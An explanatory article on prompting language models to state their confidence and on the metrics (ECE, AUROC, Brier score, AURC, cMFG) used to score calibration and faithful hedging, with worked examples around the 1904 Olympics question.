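# Structured prompts for eliciting uncertainty from language models, and how they compare with unstructured requests

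## What it means to ask a language model how sure it is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing, then usually train it further to follow instructions. People use the resulting model to answer questions, but some of its answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads just like a right one. One obvious response is to ask the model how sure it is. The request can be loose ("say so if you're not certain"), or it can be a structured protocol, which is a prompt or sequence of prompts that fixes what the model rates, on what scale, at what point, and how several replies combine into one estimate. Whether the extra structure helps depends a good deal on what one compares it with.

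The example throughout is the question "Which city hosted the 1904 Olympics?" The answer is St. Louis. Chicago is the tempting wrong answer because the International Olympic Committee chose it in 1901 and moved the Games only after St. Louis began planning rival athletic events for its World's Fair. Accurate histories therefore mention Chicago and the 1904 Games together.

### Probabilities of words and probabilities of claims

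A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks the most likely one or draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "The 1904 Olympics took place in", a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "St" and 0.25 to "Chicago". A reader might naturally take the 0.6 to mean that the model is 60% confident that St. Louis was the host.

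The probability a model gives to the words of its answer sometimes roughly matches the chance that the answer is correct. On multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single letter, base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) often give the letters probabilities that match how often they turn out correct. The probability is less reliable when an answer can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". All three make the same claim, but the probability is split among them, so a claim with enough paraphrases can have a low probability in every wording. A false statement can also have a high probability. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives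 the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word follows easily from the ones before it.

Training on human feedback adds another distortion. In the first stage of training, a model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If six in ten comparable passages continue one way, it should give that continuation a probability of 0.6. In the later stage, people compare replies, and an algorithm shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) explains that this second objective pushes probability onto the preferred answer and does not reward matching frequencies. The 0.6 on St. Louis may rise towards 1, which does no harm here, but the same can happen on questions where the answer the model rates most likely is wrong.

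Nakkiran and colleagues observed this in three versions of the same model. The base model and a version trained further on example answers had fairly trustworthy probabilities, but a version that was also trained on preferences was markedly overconfident. The way benchmarks are graded probably makes overconfidence worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats an argument that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a blind guess is always the better policy.

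### Three sources of a confidence estimate

The 0.6 in the example is token confidence, which is computed directly from the probabilities of the words in the answer. This takes little compute, but many commercial services do not provide the probabilities. One variant avoids the paraphrase problem by showing the model a finished claim, asking whether it is true, and using the probability of the token "Yes" as the confidence.

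Confidence can be estimated from text alone by asking a model the same question many times, with random sampling switched on, and counting how often the answers match. If the imaginary model answers St. Louis in 65 runs out of 100 and Chicago in 30, its confidence in St. Louis is 65%, regardless of wording. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers per question and, where the wording varied, had another model group them by meaning. For base models that answered directly, the share of answers in the largest group matched accuracy well. But agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a stable answer can be wrong. A model that had thoroughly absorbed the Chicago mistake would answer Chicago in all 100 runs. Agreement can also be too low. When base models wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems, the most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality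 of the answers.

Verbalized confidence is whatever the model writes about its own certainty, such as "95%" or "fairly sure". It requires only one reply and no access to the model's internals, and it is about the claim rather than the phrasing. But the model generates the "95" token by token, just as it generates the answer, and nothing in that process forces it to equal the 60% or the 65%. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured stated and token confidence on the same answers. In part of its tests, stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 points above token confidence and 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

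In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) compared these sources with small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The classifiers were the most reliable, but they require labeled examples and access to the model's weights. For models trained to follow instructions, Mahaut and colleagues considered both agreement and verbalized confidence workable substitutes.

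In their best-known result, Tian and colleagues found that the confidences stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were better calibrated than estimates of the models' own probabilities, often with half the error. They estimated those probabilities from ten sampled answers per question because the services did not generally provide token probabilities. The study therefore compared stated confidence with agreement among ten answers, and it leaves open how stated confidence would compare with actual token probabilities.

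### Four ways to ask

The table shows the example question with four different additions. The wording and the replies are invented.

| Kind of prompt | Added to the question | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| No request for uncertainty | Nothing | St. Louis hosted the 1904 Olympics. |
| Free-form request | Hedge your answer if you are unsure. | It was probably St. Louis, though I may be confusing it with Chicago. |
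| Bare numeric request | Give your answer and your confidence from 0 to 100. | St. Louis. Confidence: 95. |
| Structured protocol | Name the two likeliest cities. Give each a probability, and give one to "any other city", so that the total is 100. Write down one reason your first choice could be wrong. Then revise the probabilities if necessary and give a final answer. | St. Louis 75, Chicago 20, other 5. Reason for doubt: the organizers first picked Chicago. Revised: St. Louis 70, Chicago 25, other 5. Final answer: St. Louis, 70. |

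Language models rarely express doubt when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, found that models asked a plain question often answered with almost complete decisiveness, even when they gave conflicting answers to the same question if asked repeatedly. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, describe a March 2025 test in which journalists asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer.

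A free-form request leaves the form of the reply to the model. Liu and colleagues tried four such requests, including "Convey your degree of confidence or uncertainty about your answer as a human would." The bare numeric request of Xiong and colleagues reads, "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer." This is already the simplest kind of structured prompt, because it specifies that the report will be a number attached to a single answer.

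Fuller protocols specify much more. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model a question and the model's own earlier answer, then tells it to choose one of ten labeled classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). The prompt forbids any explanation and prescribes the format of the last line. The fixed format helps a program find the confidence in the reply, which it must do before the confidence can be scored. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* treats replies with no readable confidence as a failure separate from overconfidence.

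The bottom three rows of the table are three different things, and much of the confusion about whether structure helps comes from treating them as two. Xiong and colleagues compare their more elaborate prompts with a bare numeric request, which they call "vanilla". When an elaborate prompt wins, this shows that it beats "Confidence: 95", but not that it beats "probably St. Louis, though I may be confusing it with Chicago", which already names the right competing answer. Liu and colleagues do start from free-form hedging, but they instead measure whether the hedges match how consistently the model repeats its answer.

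A bare request for a number may be a weak baseline for judging structured prompts. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) put one model in situations where it should have been uncertain and varied how it reported its confidence. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, in 27% when the measure was whether it abstained, and in 80% when it gave a number, usually the top of the scale. One model is weak evidence for a general rule, but if the pattern is common, a structured prompt could do much better than a bare numeric request and still only make up for the harm done by asking for a number.

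### Calibration and discrimination

A single reply cannot show whether a model's stated confidence was good. If a model gives St. Louis 70% and St. Louis is correct, that does not mean 70% was too low. Judging stated confidence requires many questions, and there are two separate things to check in the results.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, it is calibrated at that level; if only 50 are right, it is overconfident. Discrimination is the extent to which right answers tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones, whether or not the stated levels are accurate.

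A model's confidence can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Tian and colleagues mention a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. A model that gave 99% to all its right answers and 97% to all its wrong ones, with half of its answers wrong, would be badly overconfident, but it would rank every right answer above every wrong one. Anyone with a set of already marked answers could convert its numbers into accurate ones. Conversion wouldn't help with the system that always reports 50%, because it gives every answer the same number.

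The distinction matters for judging prompts because a prompt that subtracts twenty points from every confidence score will improve an overconfident model's calibration without changing its discrimination. Similarly, Xiong and colleagues found that suitable prompts could cut calibration error substantially, while telling right answers from wrong ones remained difficult. Someone weighing a risk needs accurate confidence levels, but someone with time to check only a tenth of the answers needs scores that rank the answers by how likely they are to be right.

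### High round numbers

Most structured protocols try to correct the same failure, which is that a model asked for a number gives a high, round one almost regardless of the question. In 2023 Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidences were mostly between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found much the same in six newer models on tests of knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. For each model, three values made up between 78% and 92% of all replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did. Smaller models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters, when asked only for a percentage, give a value close to the maximum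 more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Rounding is a minor problem by itself. People round too, and as Ulmer and colleagues point out, listeners take "65%" as an approximation. Giving the same number to easy and hard questions does more harm. Even so, Dai and Wang found that ranking answers by these numbers still placed right ones above wrong ones reasonably well.

The confidences a model gives to competing answers also fail to add up correctly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected a confidence for each of four answer options, only one of which could be correct, so the four should have totaled 100%. Averaged over models, the totals ran from about 135% to about 315%, depending on the method and on whose answer the option appeared to be. In the running example, a model might give St. Louis 90% in one conversation and Chicago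 80% in the next. A protocol that asks for both confidences at once and requires them to total 100% rules out that contradiction, but it doesn't guarantee that the split is right.

Researchers do not yet fully understand why models report such high confidence. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models may be imitating the way people talk about confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the inflation to a small set of internal components that produce high confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of them improved calibration considerably. All the models it examined had undergone instruction training, which may have strengthened the tendency.

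### Where the idea came from

Structured questioning is older than language models. Ecologists, engineers and doctors often need estimates that existing data can't supply, and experts tend to be overconfident when questioned informally. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people about future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Participants answered fixed questions asking for a best estimate with upper and lower bounds, then held a discussion and privately gave a second estimate. Work of this kind inspired the prompts used by Xiong and colleagues. Tian and colleagues drew on the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before answering. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) runs an expert-panel procedure with language models as the panelists.

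Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced the practice of having a model write down its own confidence in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, and called it "verbalized probability". Their work concerned training more than prompting. They measured how often GPT-3 was right on each type of addition and subtraction problem, then trained it to state that share as its confidence, without changing its answers. On new questions with several correct answers, the stated confidence did better than measures based on token probabilities. On multiplication and division, it did worse than those measures and no better than a constant guess.

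Lin and colleagues found that fifty worked examples in the prompt did almost as well as such training. This hinted that models could state meaningful confidence without the training, though Lin and colleagues had expected them to need it. A year later, Tian and colleagues obtained usable confidence estimates from commercial chatbots just by asking, and prompting became a common approach. Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 papers published since 2022 and found that most considered only confidence expressed as numbers.

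## How stated confidence is scored

Scoring stated confidence requires a list of answers marked right or wrong, with the confidence the model gave for each. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For hedges such as "probably", the usual score is instead faithfulness, which compares the wording with how consistently the model repeats the answer.

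Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right, and three different prompts ask for its confidence in each answer. Prompt A yields 90% for every answer, and prompt B yields 60%. Prompt C yields 95% for five answers, all of them right, and 75% for the other five, only one of which is right.

| Prompt | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
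| B | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| C | 95% on five, 75% on five | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.2325 | 0.14 |

Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for the other three. The best prompt depends on the score used, because the scores measure different things.

### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width. Within each bin, one takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

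$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. Prompt A's answers all fall in one bin, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0.30. Prompt C's answers are split evenly between two bins, with a gap of 0.05 in the upper bin and 0.55 in the lower, so its ECE is also 0.30.

Prompt B has a perfect ECE of 0, but its confidence scores are just prompt A's with 30 points subtracted from each, and they don't help find the four wrong answers.

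### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but it is easier to understand as a contest between pairs. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. A pair counts 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, one half if the two are tied, and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_{+}n_{-}}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

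where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. Under prompt C, the right answer wins 20 of them and ties the other 4, which gives 22/24, or 0.92. Under A and B every pair is a tie, so both have 0.50.

The level of confidence does not affect AUROC. If the model had said 9.5% and 7.5% instead of 95% and 75%, C's AUROC would still be 0.92. AUROC also gives every pair the same weight, although someone who plans to use only the most confident answers cares mainly about errors among those answers.

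The risk-coverage curve is closer to that use. One sorts the answers from most to least confident, keeps the top $k$, and records the share of errors among them (the risk). Coverage is the share of answers kept, $k/n$. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average risk over all values of $k$:

$$\text{risk}(k)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(1-y_{(i)}\bigr),\qquad \text{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\text{risk}(k)$$

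where $y_{(i)}$ is the outcome for the $i$-th most confident answer. Under C the risk is zero up to half coverage and then climbs to 0.4. The values in the table follow the rule that Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use for ties, which is to order tied answers at random and take the expected result.

AURC depends on accuracy as well as on ranking. With four wrong answers out of ten, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.11. A prompt that raises accuracy will usually lower AURC, even if the confidences don't separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

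### The Brier score and honest probabilities

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Under prompt A, the penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 for each right answer and 0.9² = 0.81 for each wrong one. The total penalty is 3.3, or 0.33 per answer.

The square gives the Brier score a property that ECE and AUROC lack. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$. The expected cost is

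$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the term before it is zero only when $q=p$, so stating the true probability minimizes the expected penalty. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. A small change to the formula can remove the property. If the penalty were the absolute difference $|c_i-y_i|$, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the score would reward overstated confidence.

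ECE doesn't reward exaggeration in this way, but it also doesn't reward accurate confidences for being more informative. Confidences of 100% and 20% would match the results for the two groups of answers under prompt C. Their ECE would be 0, the same as for a flat 60% on every answer. The Brier score would be 0.08 for 100% and 20%, and 0.24 for the flat 60%. AUROC would be the same for 100% and 20% as for 95% and 75%, because the order is the same.

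Another common proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. A single wrong answer at 100% confidence therefore gets an infinite penalty. Because models' stated confidence is so often 100%, evaluators in practice have to cap it slightly below that.

A variant of ECE shows what the Brier score is made of. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the root at the end:

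$$\text{RMSCE}=\sqrt{\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr)^2}$$

*AugMix* (2019), a paper on image recognition, notes that the Brier score equals the square of this error plus refinement, which is the average of accuracy times one minus accuracy at each confidence level. The scores are 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33 for A, 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for B, and 0.1525 + 0.08 = 0.2325 for C. B and C score almost the same for opposite reasons. B's confidence levels match its accuracy but don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, whereas C's separate right from wrong answers well but don't match its accuracy.

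That mixing is also the Brier score's weakness, because you can't tell from one number which part has changed. The score also depends on accuracy. A model that gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and always says 95% has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than C, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare across different sets of questions, or across prompts that change the answers.

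### Bins

ECE depends on where the bin boundaries fall. With ten bins of equal width, 90%, 95% and 100% all land in the top bin, along with most of the answers models give. ECE is then close to the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and overconfidence and underconfidence within the bin can cancel. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on half its answers and gets all of them right, and gives 100% on the other half and gets nine in ten right. It is less accurate when it is more confident, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is 0. With separate bins for the two confidence levels, the ECE would be 0.10.

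One alternative is to put the same number of answers in each bin. *AugMix* uses bins of 100 answers, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, uses a bin setting of 40 for its 398 problems. But if half the answers have a confidence of exactly 95%, equal-sized bins must split that group, and which answers go in which bin depends on an arbitrary sorting order.

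Chance also affects ECE when bins are small. If a model states 60% confidence on ten questions and has a true 60% chance of answering each correctly, it will get exactly six right only about one time in four. The rest of the time, its ECE on those questions will be at least 0.10, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

Binning choices don't always change a conclusion. Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token confidence in 20 combinations of model and dataset, and replaced ten-bin ECE with three measures that use no fixed bins. This changed the measured difference between the two kinds of confidence by 0.027 or less on average, and by 0.092 in the most extreme case. Binning is probably a bigger problem when comparing ECEs from different papers.

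### Ties and interpolation

Models that state their confidence using only a few different numbers produce many ties, which cause trouble for any score based on ranking. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the open model Qwen3-32B to label 872 film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence. The model used eight different numbers, and more than half of its confidences were 95%. This left few places to set a threshold. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of labels gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% required the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

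The methods were scored by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), a relative of AURC for which higher is better. The curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. It has measured points only at the available thresholds, so the software has to fill in the rest. Linear interpolation draws a straight line from one point to the next, as if accuracy rose steadily. Stepwise interpolation holds accuracy at its last level until the next threshold.

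With Prompt A, the model says 90% every time, so the curve has only two points. Keeping every answer gives 60% accuracy, and rejecting every answer counts as 100% by convention. A straight line between these points gives an area of 0.80, while a step gives 0.60. Because every answer has the same stated confidence, rejecting some can't be expected to improve the accuracy of the rest, so the extra 0.20 is an artifact of the straight line.

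In the experiments of Merdjanovska and colleagues, switching from straight lines to steps moved one of the five methods from first place to last. This method asked the model for a label four times and used the share of matching replies as the confidence. Its average score over four datasets fell from 0.808 to 0.683. Four replies can produce only a few different shares, so many confidence values were tied. Token confidence had almost no ties and scored 0.723 either way. Straight lines also inflated the score of the bare numeric request, which fell from 0.758 to 0.713 with steps.

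Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps, which are exactly right for prompt A but can make the score somewhat too low in other cases. Under prompt C, the area is 0.90 with lines and 0.80 with steps, but a user who rejected the 75% answers one by one in random order would get about 0.86. Merdjanovska and colleagues describe steps as the default for AUROC, but the usual half point for a tie is equivalent to a straight line. The line is correct for AUROC because it gives an uninformative prompt a score of 0.50.

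They also proposed a way to break the ties. When a model writes "95", it has assigned a probability to every digit it could have written in each position. Their method averages over those digits instead of taking the written ones at face value:

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(\text{tens}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

If the tens digit was 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit was 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, the result is 63 + 24 + 4 = 91%. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true. With Qwen3-32B, this weighting raised the stepwise area from 0.713 for the bare numeric request to 0.736, without extra compute. On the film reviews, a user could now reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels.

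The gain probably overstates how much the digits add. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed. Stepwise scoring penalizes ties, so breaking them improves the score even when done at random. Adding a little random noise to prompt C's confidences, for example, would raise its expected area from 0.80 to 0.86. The finer thresholds are still useful in practice when token probabilities are available.

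### Temperature scaling

A model's numbers don't have to be used as they come. If the same model and prompt have already produced a few hundred marked answers, one can fit a correction and apply it to new ones. Temperature scaling is the simplest widely used correction, with a single adjustable number $\tau$. (It is separate from the temperature setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.) The method was designed for classifiers that compute a raw score $z_i$ for each option, and it divides the scores by $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities:

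$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A value above 1 flattens the probabilities and a value below 1 sharpens them. A chatbot that writes "0.99" supplies no raw scores, and Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, showed that putting its stated probabilities into the formula directly distorts them. With two options and $\tau=1$, which should change nothing, 0.99 becomes 0.73. They take logarithms of the stated probabilities first, which is equivalent to

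$$\hat p_i=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

In the Olympics example, the structured protocol first produced 75% for St. Louis, 20% for Chicago and 5% for other cities. With $\tau=2$, these become 56%, 29% and 15%. St. Louis still has the highest probability, so the answer doesn't change.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three text classification tasks with models that are now old. Mixtral's ECE on labeling emotions fell from 16.9% to 4.9%, with accuracy unchanged at 51.4%. Claude 3 Sonnet's results on the same task show the risk of relying on ECE. Its ECE halved, from 7.8% to 3.9%, but its logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, got worse, rising from 2.106 to 2.301.

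A $\tau$ of about 5.4 turns 90% into 60%, and so turns prompt A's confidences into prompt B's. If a new prompt's only benefit is lower overall confidence, this simple correction is an alternative to it. Temperature scaling can't add discrimination, because it keeps single confidences in the same order. It also can't fully correct prompt C, whose 75% should be 20%, because it never moves a number across 50%. A more flexible correction could make that change and lower C's Brier score to 0.08, but no correction based on the stated number alone could bring A or B below 0.24.

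Corrections also depend on the conditions they were fitted under. Kim and Kang fitted isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never falls, to token confidences computed after one prompt, then applied it to token confidences for the same answers computed after another. The Brier score was on average 0.12 to 0.15 worse than with a correction fitted to the second prompt. They did not run this test on stated confidence, but the result is a good reason to refit after any change of wording.

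### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known published results on stated confidence come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in over a hundred subjects, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues gave every model the same template, which asks for reasoning, a final answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Another model marks the answers, and the score is the RMS calibration error, written as a percentage. The template is essentially a plain request for a number after some reasoning. Because every model gets the same template, the results allow comparisons between models but can't show whether a different prompt would have worked better for any of them.

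In the first results, eight models had accuracies between 2.7% and 13.4% and calibration errors between 73% and 89%. These results were poor partly because the organizers had kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. A model that states 92% confidence in every answer and gets 3% right has a calibration error of 89%, which it could have cut to almost zero by stating 3% every time.

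Errors have since fallen. The table combines some of those early results with later ones from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, updated in September 2026. The last column adds accuracy and RMS error. The RMS error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so this sum is roughly the highest average confidence the model could have stated.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Highest possible average confidence (%) |
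|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 92 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 91 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |

Much of the improvement may reflect higher accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is what a model with its accuracy would get with a stated confidence of 97% on every question. The most accurate entry on the leaderboard, at 54.8%, still has an error of 39%. But the second most accurate entry, at 46.5%, has an error of only 20%, so its average confidence can't have been much above 67%. That model and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answer almost the same share of questions correctly under the same template, but their stated confidence differs greatly.

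Phan and colleagues read high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination, or confident invention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model could invent every answer, give each 0% confidence, and have a calibration error of zero. The marking is also imperfect. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the public answers, and *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the benchmark, reports that such flaws bias both accuracy and calibration scores.

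## Free-form hedging and structured instructions for hedging

Some replies express uncertainty in prose, as in "It was probably St. Louis." Researchers usually score such hedges for faithfulness, which is how well they match the model's consistency across repeated answers. This differs from calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. A model that answers "Chicago" every time and never hedges is perfectly faithful, even if the answer is wrong.

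### How a hedge gets a score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed this standard and a way to measure it in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* A model that is equally likely to give either of two contradictory answers should hedge its reply. Their measure penalizes both too much hedging and too little.

Liu and colleagues adapted the method for their MetaFaith experiments. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, splits the reply into separate claims and rates the decisiveness of each. The model under test then answers the same question 20 more times, and Gemini checks whether each new reply agrees with the claim. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as 0 and an unclear case as 0.5, and the average is the claim's self-consistency. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between decisiveness $d_n$ and self-consistency $s_n$ over the $N$ claims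 in the reply:

$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lvert d_n-s_n\rvert$$

Suppose the reply is "The 1904 Olympics took place in the United States, probably in St. Louis." The first claim has a decisiveness of 1, and all 20 further replies agree with it. The second has a decisiveness of about 0.69, the value for "probably" in Gemini's instructions, and 13 of the 20 replies agree with it, so its self-consistency is 0.65. The gaps between decisiveness and self-consistency are 0 and 0.04, and the reply scores 0.98. The unhedged answer "St. Louis hosted the 1904 Olympics" would score 0.65.

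The measures of decisiveness and self-consistency are both imperfect. When Liu and colleagues inserted common hedges into 300 answers, Gemini's ratings correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of the same hedges, compared with only 0.21 under the earlier rating setup of Yona and colleagues. Self-consistency works badly when a model doesn't really answer. GPT-4o mini replied that the authorship of *The New Troy* was uncertain, and it gave much the same reply each time, so its self-consistency was 1.0. Its decisiveness was 0.35, so a consistent admission of ignorance counted as far too much hedging.

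### What constant hedging would score

A plain average of faithfulness favors models that seldom waver. If 19 of every 20 answers are fully self-consistent, a model that never hedges scores at least 0.95. Yona and colleagues therefore average within each level of self-consistency first, and then give every level equal weight. The result is the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG:

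$$\text{cMFG}=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim U[0,1]}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[F\mid s=v]\,\bigr]\approx\frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10}\bar F_b$$

Here $v$ is a level of self-consistency, with all levels from 0 to 1 equally likely. In practice the levels are split into ten bins of equal width, and $\bar F_b$ is the average faithfulness in bin $b$.

A perfect score is 1, but it is harder to say what 0.6 means. A calculation helps here. It is not a result from any of these papers, and it assumes that self-consistency is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model that words every answer with the same decisiveness $d$ then has an average gap of

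$$\int_0^1\lvert d-v\rvert\,dv=\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}$$

| How the model words its answers | Average gap | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Always flat, decisiveness 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Decisiveness picked at random from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always "probably", decisiveness 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Always middling, decisiveness 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Decisiveness rises exactly with self-consistency, but only from 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
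| The most misleading wording possible | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Two models with different faults can both score 0.75. One hedges every answer to the same middling degree, so readers can't tell its firm answers from its shaky ones. The other's wording ranks its answers perfectly but always sounds somewhat too sure.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is independent of its confidence, and puts current models between 0.5 and 0.7. A model that is always fully decisive does score 0.5, but other ways of hedging that are just as independent of confidence can score up to 0.75. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore doesn't prove that a model's hedges reflect its confidence.

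According to *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), the bins also lower the score of a model whose self-consistency covers only part of the scale, even if its wording fits perfectly there. That paper proposes a revised score, cMFG\*. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that cMFG\* covers only the range the model actually uses, with equal numbers of answers in each bin and more weight for wider bins. In a comparison of the two scores, the methods ranked in broadly the same order. The revised score still rewards uniform hedging, and can reward it more than the original does. If self-consistency is spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, a constant decisiveness of 0.8 is off by only 0.1 on average and would score 0.90.

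### Free-form requests and twelve structured strategies

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 datasets covering subjects such as factual questions, science, mathematics and common sense. They compared four free-form requests for uncertainty with a question that included no such request. The plainest told the model to give a precise hedge if it was uncertain. The others asked it to hedge according to its "genuine" confidence, to express confidence as a human would, or to rely only on its own perception.

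With no request, the models' average cMFG scores ran from 0.36 to 0.54. The plainest request raised the average for all 16 models, sometimes only slightly, to between 0.39 and 0.60. The wording of the free-form request made little consistent difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with the request to answer as a human would (0.60, against 0.53 for the plainest request), but the same wording was the worst of the four for GPT-4o mini. Even when Liu and colleagues picked the best prompt for each dataset after seeing the results, no model averaged more than 0.62.

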